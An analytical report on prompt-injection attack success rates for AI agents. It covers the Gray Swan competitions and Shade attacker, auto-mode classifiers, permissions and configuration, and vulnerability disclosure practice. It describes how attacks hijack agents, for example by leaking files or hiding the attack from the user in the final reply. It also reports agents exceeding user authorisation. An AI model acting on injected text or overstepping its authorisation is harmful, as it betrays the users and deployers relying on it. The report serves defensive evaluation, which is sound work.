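Two of the defences rely on how the prompt is worded. One marks off trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, the built-in fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first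 defence and 178 on the second.

These results are about as convincing as results of this kind get, because the researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring. But they placed no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that takes days of computing to break therefore gets the same verdict as one that fails in a minute, though the difference would matter to a deployer. The rates also aren't comparable across defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used.

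*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes newer defences that place a fixed policy between the model and its tools, so that even a hijacked model can't take a forbidden action. Developers of several of these systems report that almost no attacks succeed against them on AgentDojo. The approach is promising, but the two wording defences also looked nearly perfect on AgentDojo, so a low success rate for its fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

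### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

Anthropic's coding test is adaptive only in a limited sense, though Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system cards and describes the test as adaptive. Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The 0.56% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July was therefore the rate for an attacker trained on the test scenarios but never against Opus 5.

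Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives per-attempt rates with extended reasoning on, followed by the number of scenarios broken. The last column shows results with the tool-result filter added.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
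| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one. The rate rose about 65-fold for Sonnet 5, 34-fold for Opus 5 and sixfold for Fable 5.1, so a reader can't correct the old figures by multiplying them all by the same constant.

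The set-up had also changed, so that a safety filter could pass a request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that got a valid response, which probably explains why Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68%. Sonnet 5 answered all of its own requests, and its rate hardly changed. The successful attacks on Fable 5.1 all hit Opus 4.8, but Anthropic confirms that the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

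The Fable 5.1 card also corrects an error in the July results. Gray Swan had labelled some coding and desktop runs as "without thinking" when the newer models were reasoning. With the setting fixed, the desktop rate for Opus 5 without extended reasoning is 3.57%, up from 0.39% in July, with 4 of 14 scenarios broken instead of 1. The possible switch to Opus 4.8 was also new in this test, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

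### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan also organises public competitions, in which human attackers can see how the model reacts and try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it. It had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tool use, 15 coding and 8 operating a desktop.

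Each scenario specified an ordinary task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply.

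The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules affected these rates a great deal. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about 68,000 of the attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An attack also had to be concealed in the agent's reply to count as a success. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the judge that checked the reply. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter passed, so without this requirement its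 rate would have been roughly four times as high.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the results of a competition depend partly on who enters.

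The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, thinks such comparisons can help users choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the correlation between capability and robustness across models was weak and not statistically significant, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

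### Two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark and updates it as new competitions finish. The benchmark therefore has several versions, and developers don't always use the same one. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would hijack GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives 27.0% for the same model and the same number of attempts.

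| | Anthropic's July card | OpenAI's September card |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for Sol within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Attacks in the set | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Competitions they came from | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| Scenarios | 28 | Not given |
| Version of Sol | The public one at the time | Possibly later than the launch version |
| Safeguards on Sol | Unknown to Anthropic | Not given |

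The obvious explanation is that the newer set is harder, and other results support it. The Fable 5.1 card uses a set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, nearly the same size as OpenAI's. From the July card to this one, the attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The rate for Fable 5 rose to 6.5% from the 2.8% that The Decoder reported in July. By then, Anthropic had begun letting its safety filters pass requests to older models, but it found that this didn't make attacks on this benchmark more successful.

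We can roughly estimate how hard the new scenarios would have to be. If OpenAI also used 37 scenarios, 28 of them from the July set, and Sol's average on those 28 was still 20.0%, the nine new scenarios would need an average of about 49% to bring the overall average to 27.0%. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives about 13.5%. Those figures are plausible for new attacks from a competition, though they rest on guesses about how the sets overlap.

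The two cards don't show that Sol became less secure between July and September, or that either company misreported Sol's security. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so Sol may have changed. Neither card gives enough information to separate the effect of such a change from the effect of the change in attacks.

Comparisons within one card are more reliable than comparisons between cards. On the same 1,810 attacks, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had an attack success rate of 8.5%, less than a third of Sol's. But OpenAI describes the tested Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" and doesn't say whether Sol had equivalent safeguards, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

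Astra's 8.5% is more fairly compared with the 4.8% from the later card than with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in the July card, which makes Astra look more than four times as easy to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition was also 8.5%, but that was the success rate of single attempts, most of them by people still experimenting. Astra's figure is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, using attacks selected because they work.

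### Attacks that worked on other models

Any benchmark made of successful attacks depends on which models people attacked to find them. Anthropic acknowledges that models in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to those models.

The competition data give some idea of the size of this effect. Of the 2,679 attacks in the rerun, 44 had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, and about 67 succeeded against it the second time. At least half of the attacks that had originally succeeded against a Claude model succeeded against it again. So at least 22 of the 67 successes, about a third, came from those 44 attacks, which made up less than 2% of the set. Without them, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 would have been about 1.7% or lower instead of 2.5%.

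For the same reason, a new model can look more robust than its predecessor even if the two are equally easy to hijack. Nobody attacked the new model in the last competition, while its predecessor may have been a target. Anthropic now leaves out models that were targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fairer, but it removes some of the older models a reader would want to compare them with.

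The browser test has a similar history. Anthropic's testers developed the attacks in the current version against Claude Opus 4.7, then reused them on other models. If the attacks in the July version were also developed against Opus 4.7, that may be why Opus 4.8, the next model in the line, had the highest rate, but it wouldn't explain the 29.7% for Mythos 5.

Selection can also make a rate too low. OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. In those tests, the success rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. The two tests count differently, but a model would naturally do best against the kind of attacker it trained with. OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out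 of training, but it mentions no such precaution for prompt injection.

One security firm's tests can produce several attack success rates for the same model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The rate was 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% in the rerun. All three rates are per attempt, but the competition figure includes everyone's failed experiments, while the other two come from attacks already selected as strong.

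### Retired tests and broken trends

Developers drop a test when their models resist nearly all the attacks in it. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, after its models scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In the competitions behind Gray Swan's early agent tests, participants broke every agent they attacked, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests, one for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and one for search and function calling.

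These decisions are sensible, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models, but they make progress hard to follow. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its system card covered prompt injection only with the connectors test, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Astra card omits that test, so a customer with both cards couldn't use it to tell whether OpenAI's agents had improved.

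Success rates also jump when a developer retires a test and replaces it with a stronger one. Anthropic plans to use the stronger Shade attacker as its main coding test from now on. A reader who compares its future coding figures with the 0.56% from July could easily conclude that its models have become much worse.

Developers can keep results partly comparable by running the old and new tests on the same models at least once, as Anthropic did with the two versions of Shade. This shows roughly how much the attacker changed, but it doesn't give a reliable factor for converting scores from one test to the other.

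### Whether permissive tests exaggerate the danger

Developers usually reply to alarming figures that test attackers have advantages real ones lack. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test practises on the exact test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt risks detection. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call their rates an upper bound on what a single injected message can do.

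The reply is correct about the absolute numbers. The 90.93% figure is not an estimate of the chance that a malicious file will hijack a company's coding agent.

The test's permissiveness is less convincing as a reason to relax, because a permissive test sets an upper bound only if the attacker is also about as good as attackers get. In July, Anthropic described its coding attacker as deliberately permissive, and that attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5. A better attacker then broke all 40. The competition's limits also favoured the models in some ways. Participants had only one message in which to succeed, and they usually had to hide what they had done, whereas a real attacker who has already copied the files may not care if the agent tells its user.

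Real attackers can also rehearse, because many agents are public products. An attacker can buy the same agent, experiment on a private account where the victim won't notice, and send only the attack that works. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor found that a planted file could make it leak confidential documents, according to VentureBeat. The attack worked with both Claude models the firm tried. An attacker who rehearses no longer needs 200 visible attempts, though the victim's own settings and permissions may still defeat the attack.

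Having outsiders attack the finished product without knowing the scenarios in advance would be a better guide to real danger. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked the company's latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the model was released.

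## Which configuration was tested and what it could reach

A bug bounty on a finished product tests the model together with the filters and approval rules the developer has added. The deployer then decides which accounts to connect, which actions to allow and which settings to change. The model, the product and the deployer's installation can therefore each have a different attack success rate. System cards usually give a rate for the model and sometimes one for the product, but only the deployer can measure the rate for the installation.

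A test result applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the exact combination of model version, settings, product, permissions and safeguards. Changing any of these can change the attack success rate, sometimes by a factor of several hundred.

### Three rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers' attacks hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts when it browsed the web without safeguards. With the safeguards then in Anthropic's products, the rate was 0.5%. In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08% for the same model with a stronger set of safeguards, called auto mode.

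Both system cards use 129 scenarios and report the same result without safeguards, so the fall in the share of attempts that succeeded, from 0.5% to 0.08%, seems to come from the safeguards alone. Out of roughly 1,290 attempts, about 400 succeeded against the unprotected model, about six against the May safeguards and one against the July safeguards. The difference between six and one is small enough that it may be partly luck. With extended reasoning switched off, no attack got past the May safeguards and one got past the July safeguards.

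Auto mode has two layers. The first is the tool-result filter from the coding test, a set of probes (small detectors trained on the model's internal workings). The second is a classifier that checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones.

Which rate applies depends on what the customer bought:

| Customer | Safeguards in place | Closest published rate |
|---|---|---|
| A company building its own browser agent on the bare programming interface | Only those the company adds | 31.5% |
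| A user of Claude in Chrome or Claude Cowork in May 2026 | The product safeguards of that date | 0.5% |
| A user of either product with auto mode on | Probes and the action classifier | 0.08% |
| A Cowork user in July 2026 with auto mode off | Probes | None |

VentureBeat warned buyers about the difference between the first two rows. The programming interface (API) that companies use to build their own software on the model lacks the safeguards behind the 0.5% rate, so that rate doesn't apply to an agent built on the API. Even 31.5% is only a starting point for such an agent, because Anthropic measured it inside Cowork's own software, and different prompts and tools could make the same model easier or harder to hijack.

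The July card has no result for the last row. Cowork always uses probes, but Anthropic tested only the unprotected model and the full auto mode. Users with auto mode off can infer only that their rate is probably between 0.08% and 31.5%, a range too wide to be much help. Their best guide may be the 0.5% rate from May.

A model's hijack rate without safeguards is also a poor guide to the product's rate with them. In the May test, attackers hijacked the unprotected Claude Mythos Preview much less often than the unprotected Opus 4.8 (5.9% against 31.5%). With safeguards on, they hijacked Mythos Preview more often (2.4% against 0.5%).

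The word "safeguards" does not identify a configuration precisely enough either. In May, Anthropic reported a rate of 23.6% "with safeguards" for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A month later, it reported 1.16% for the same model under the same heading, and explained in the text and a footnote that the safeguards were newer. According to Anthropic, an earlier set of safeguards lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the set that replaced it lowered the rate to 1.4%.

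### Extended reasoning and confirmation rules

Deployers can often switch extended reasoning on or off, usually to trade quality against speed and cost. The switch affects security too, but not in a consistent direction. These are Anthropic's per-attempt rates from May, without safeguards:

| Model and surface | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
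| Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 10.43% |
| Opus 4.7, browser | 40.0% | 41.1% |

Turning reasoning off, as a company might to save money, made Opus 4.8 more than twice as easy to hijack in the coding test but a little over half as easy to hijack in the browser test. It made almost no difference for Opus 4.7 in the browser test. A deployer therefore needs the rate for its own setting and surface, and can't work it out from the rates for other settings or surfaces.

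Confirmation rules require an agent to ask the user for approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. OpenAI tested its models with and without these rules in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave the agents many chances to do something the user didn't want. The test measured the agents' own mistakes rather than hijacking by an attacker.

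| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, so the improvement between the two models depends on the configuration. Sol's overall rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Quoting the larger improvement would be accurate, but most users would experience the smaller one because the policy is on by default.

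If a company builds its own agent on either model without a confirmation policy, the columns without a policy are closer to its situation. Switching from Sol to Astra or adding a confirmation policy to Sol would then help a great deal. But the policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, so asking for confirmation may do little to prevent some kinds of harm.

The policy may not reduce prompt injection by the same amount, because it is a set of instructions to the model, and an attacker who has taken control of the model may be able to make it ignore them. An approval step enforced by ordinary software outside the model would be harder to get around.

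### Versions, names and corrections

An upgrade can make an agent safer in one job and less safe in another. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, the rate without safeguards fell from 40.0% to 31.5% in the browser but rose from 2.34% to 7.03% in coding and from 0.46% to 7.14% on the desktop. With safeguards, the desktop rate still rose from 0.61% to 5.11%. For coding, Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression with safeguards on and argued that the new model struck a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. A deployer whose desktop agent moved to the new version automatically might not have known that its rate had changed.

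A model's name does not always identify the configuration that was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Anthropic sells them with different safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for the pair states which one was tested for each section. Otherwise, a reader could easily apply a result from the restricted version to the generally available one, or the reverse.

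Published results can also change. OpenAI released its Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had revised it on three dates by the end of the month. It corrected Astra's health results because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration, and it added results on updated versions of some alignment tests. OpenAI lists these changes with their dates at the top of the card, so readers can say which edition a figure came from. Without that log, someone who found both the original and corrected figures would have no easy way to tell which to trust.

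### The commissioned test of auto mode

Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands one at a time by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check, but riskier actions, such as running most shell commands, go to the classifier first. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them can't influence it directly.

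Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Some reached the agent as text and others through browser screenshots.

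| Agent | Approval checks off | Automatic checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.205, with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex 0.144.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result of zero successful attacks with auto mode on covers Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It is a good result, but it is due mostly to the models rather than to auto mode. If the 0.09% average without auto mode covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode very little to prevent. Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, cut the number of successful attacks against Sol from 137 to 42. The test is therefore more informative about OpenAI's safeguard than about the one Anthropic was launching.

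Anthropic discloses several of the test's limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. The attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7, not against any of the tested models. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results on 7 August, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date. Because the test had only 72 scenarios, the result of zero is also compatible with attacks being able to succeed in about 4% of similar scenarios.

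Anthropic has published several other results for the same classifier, and none of them is zero:

| What the classifier had to block | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
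| A dangerous command planted in each of 1,053 coding sessions | 11% |

The first two results come from an earlier version. All four are consistent with the zero, because they measure how often the classifier misses a dangerous action that the agent has already proposed, and the models in the Trajectory Labs test hardly ever proposed one. The 17% is the relevant figure for a deployer worried that its agent will delete the wrong database, since that can happen without an attacker.

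Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. Its fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Accepting more misses for fewer false alarms is probably sensible for a coding tool, since people tend to switch off safeguards that keep interrupting them. A safeguard's strictness is therefore another setting that affects the result.

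Manual approval seems to be worse for most people. In Anthropic's study with the planted commands, paid testers refused only 13.6% of them, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see, so they probably aren't reading each one closely.

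Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used an attack outside the Trajectory Labs set to hijack Opus 5 in auto mode in 10 of 15 runs, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. According to his paraphrase in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

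Fifteen runs are far too few to give a general success rate, and Rehberger doesn't claim one. They do show that the 0% applied to a particular set of attacks. Anthropic's reply is consistent with its announcement, which had already warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Still, "no attack succeeded" is much easier to remember than "best-effort classifier", and a buyer who has heard only the first phrase will probably give the agent more access.

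An installation can also differ from the tested configuration without anyone attacking it. When auto mode became the default on some plans, Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through the API still had to turn it on. In June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Administrators can also set the classifier to trust places beyond the project's code repository, such as the company's cloud storage. The agent may need this to do its work, but it makes the classifier less likely to block data sent there.

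### What a hijacked agent can reach

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the results. He also wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the best models have proved very good at getting through firewalls when they trust the source of their instructions. Rehberger similarly recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections. Both approaches limit the damage when an attack gets past the safeguards.

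An attack success rate does not measure what an attacker can do after taking control of the agent. That depends on what the agent can read, which actions it can take, and whether anyone can undo them.

Suppose a museum and a property management company use the same browser agent, with the same model and settings, and attackers succeed in 0.5% of their attempts against each. If each organisation faces 1,000 attempts a year, it can expect about five hijackings.

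The museum's agent visits other museums' websites and compiles a calendar of exhibitions. It isn't logged in to anything, and it can write to only one spreadsheet. An attacker might add false entries or delete real ones five times a year, and each time someone on the staff would have to spend an afternoon fixing the calendar.

The property company's agent looks up contractors while logged in to the company's email and payment system. It can pay invoices of up to $2,000 without approval, and the mailbox contains tenants' bank details and copies of their passports. If each attacker makes one payment, the company loses $10,000 in a year. Each of them could also copy the tenants' documents, which nobody can undo.

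Better safeguards would help the property company, but not enough to make it as safe as the museum. If they cut the attack success rate to 0.08%, the company could still expect about four hijackings every five years, any of which could expose every tenant. If the museum turned off its safeguards, the rate would be 31.5% and it would suffer 315 hijackings a year, but the worst outcome would still be a useless calendar. The property company would gain more from moving the tenants' documents out of the agent's reach and requiring a person to approve payments to new recipients than from better safeguards, even though neither change would alter the 0.5% chance that an attacker takes control of the agent.

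Permissions can affect a published rate as well, depending on how the tester defines success. If an attack counts only when money leaves the account, an agent that can't make payments will have a rate of zero, no matter how easily strangers can steer it. The lack of a payment tool does protect against theft, but that protection would disappear as soon as somebody connected one. A tester who wants to measure how well the model itself resists attacks has to give the agent enough access for the attack to work, and readers need to know what access it had.

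Some published results do include consequences. OpenAI's workplace table separates unauthorised transactions from data leaks and destructive actions, so a company whose agent can't spend money can ignore the transaction results. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 might mean deleting records from a live database. Anthropic included only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

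People chose their own mode, so the manual group may have been doing riskier work. The grades also depend on a model's judgment and cover all kinds of harmful actions, not just prompt injection. But they distinguish a lost scratch file from a lost customer database, which an attack success rate can't do.

A deployer has to test its own installation. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which published rate applies to their integration, then attack their own set-up before it goes live, using its real prompts, permissions and data access. The property company could do this with an empty payment account and a copy of its mailbox filled with invented tenants.

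## How much to disclose, to whom and when

Suppose the property company tests its agent and finds an email that makes the agent pay a stranger's invoice. The company could tell only the agent's developer, warn other customers as well, or publish the email for anyone to try. Software researchers have argued about this choice for decades, and many now report a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. That compromise works less well for agents, because a developer may not be able to fix the flaw by that date, or ever.

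### Full disclosure, secrecy and deadlines

In 2001, computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda did billions of dollars of damage. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) argued that security researchers shared the blame because they had published what amounted to blueprints for the worms. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, so his employer stood to gain from silence, but writing a worm does take much less skill once somebody else has found the flaw and shown how to use it.

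The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw's details for everyone. He did so in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), a reply to Culp, and again in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He rejected two assumptions he saw behind the argument for secrecy, that attackers can't find flaws on their own and that companies will pay to fix flaws nobody knows about.

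Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before it is made public, but does not keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, point out that vendors provide the fixes but others can also find the flaws. Originally, the vendor also chose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that the company's researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

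CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, had set a deadline much earlier. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. Government Technology quoted Allan Paller, research director of a security institute, as saying that the "bad guys don't need 45 days".

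The 45-day rule is still in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC argues there that a large organisation would struggle to meet a shorter deadline, and that without responsible disclosure, researchers often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC largely agreed with Culp about exploits, the working code or instructions for an attack. It said in 2000 that published exploits help few people compared with the number they hurt.

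Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor ships a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A vendor that is nearly finished can get 14 extra days, but the deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes 90 days as a common deadline. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix is available.

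### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

By July 2025, Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them, about 4.5%, before users could get a patch. Schoen (2022) calculated that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 days for those reported in 2021.

The deadline may not fully explain the faster fixes. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the averages depend on which products the team chose to study. Vendors may also work faster for Project Zero than for other finders because they know it will publish. One early figure was also too high. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 95% of recent bugs within 90 days, but it counted only bugs both reported and fixed since the previous October. The post appeared in February, so the count would have left out many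 slow fixes that were still unfinished.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data on vendor patching from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately disclosed flaws sooner than public ones, perhaps because finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concludes that privately disclosed flaws take about 35% longer to patch. That looks like a misreading, unless the variable is coded the opposite way from the post's description. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means faster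 patching, and the average effect of private disclosure is positive. The model also fits the data poorly, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

Publication doesn't guarantee a quick fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages. Maintainers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

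Disclosure deadlines probably speed up fixes, but the best evidence is still one well-funded team's experience before and after it adopted them. Better evidence would require the date each vendor learned of each flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) covers 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, and none of their public records includes that date.

### Applying the deadlines to agents

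Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, so it would have missed both CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and Project Zero's 90-day deadline. If Aim Security reported the flaw as soon as it found it, in January 2025, the first deadline would have passed by mid-March and the second by about the start of May. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that the time a vendor gets affects the quality of its patch as well as the speed, so a stricter deadline might have produced more incomplete fixes like the one in April.

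A company that runs an agent on its own servers should need less time than most vendors to get a fix to users. In Schoen's data on open-source browsers, fixes took an average of 46 days to reach users, including 37 days when the finished fix was waiting for a release. Microsoft, by contrast, could change Copilot for all its customers at once.

EchoLeak suited coordinated disclosure quite well, apart from the slow repair. One vendor was responsible, its fix eventually worked, and keeping the details private until then protected customers. Attacks on the underlying models are much harder to handle this way.

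When an attack transfers between models, no single vendor can deal with it alone. Many of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition transferred in this way. Anyone who finds one has to warn several competing vendors, and publishing it as soon as the first vendor is ready exposes the other vendors' customers. Bieringer and colleagues add that companies often reuse models and data from elsewhere, and that teams tend to assume security is another team's responsibility.

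Project Zero allowed 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Researchers who study agents now do something similar on a smaller scale. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes an attack on agents, notified the provider of every model it tested, as well as four vendors of browser agents and two vendors of attack detectors. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, with more time where a fix was under way.

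Even when every affected company is notified, some may not act. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reported flaws to Google and two smaller companies on the same day in July. Google's reward programme declined the reports, and the other two companies had not responded by the time the paper came out.

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that a fix will end the flaw. Cattell and Ghosh point out that problems in models are often probabilistic, with no clear line between exploitable and safe. Suppose a developer retrains its model and cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 2%. The developer might call that fixed, but an attacker who sends 50 emails would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The finder and the developer could avoid an argument by agreeing in advance on a target rate and on who will rerun the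 attack.

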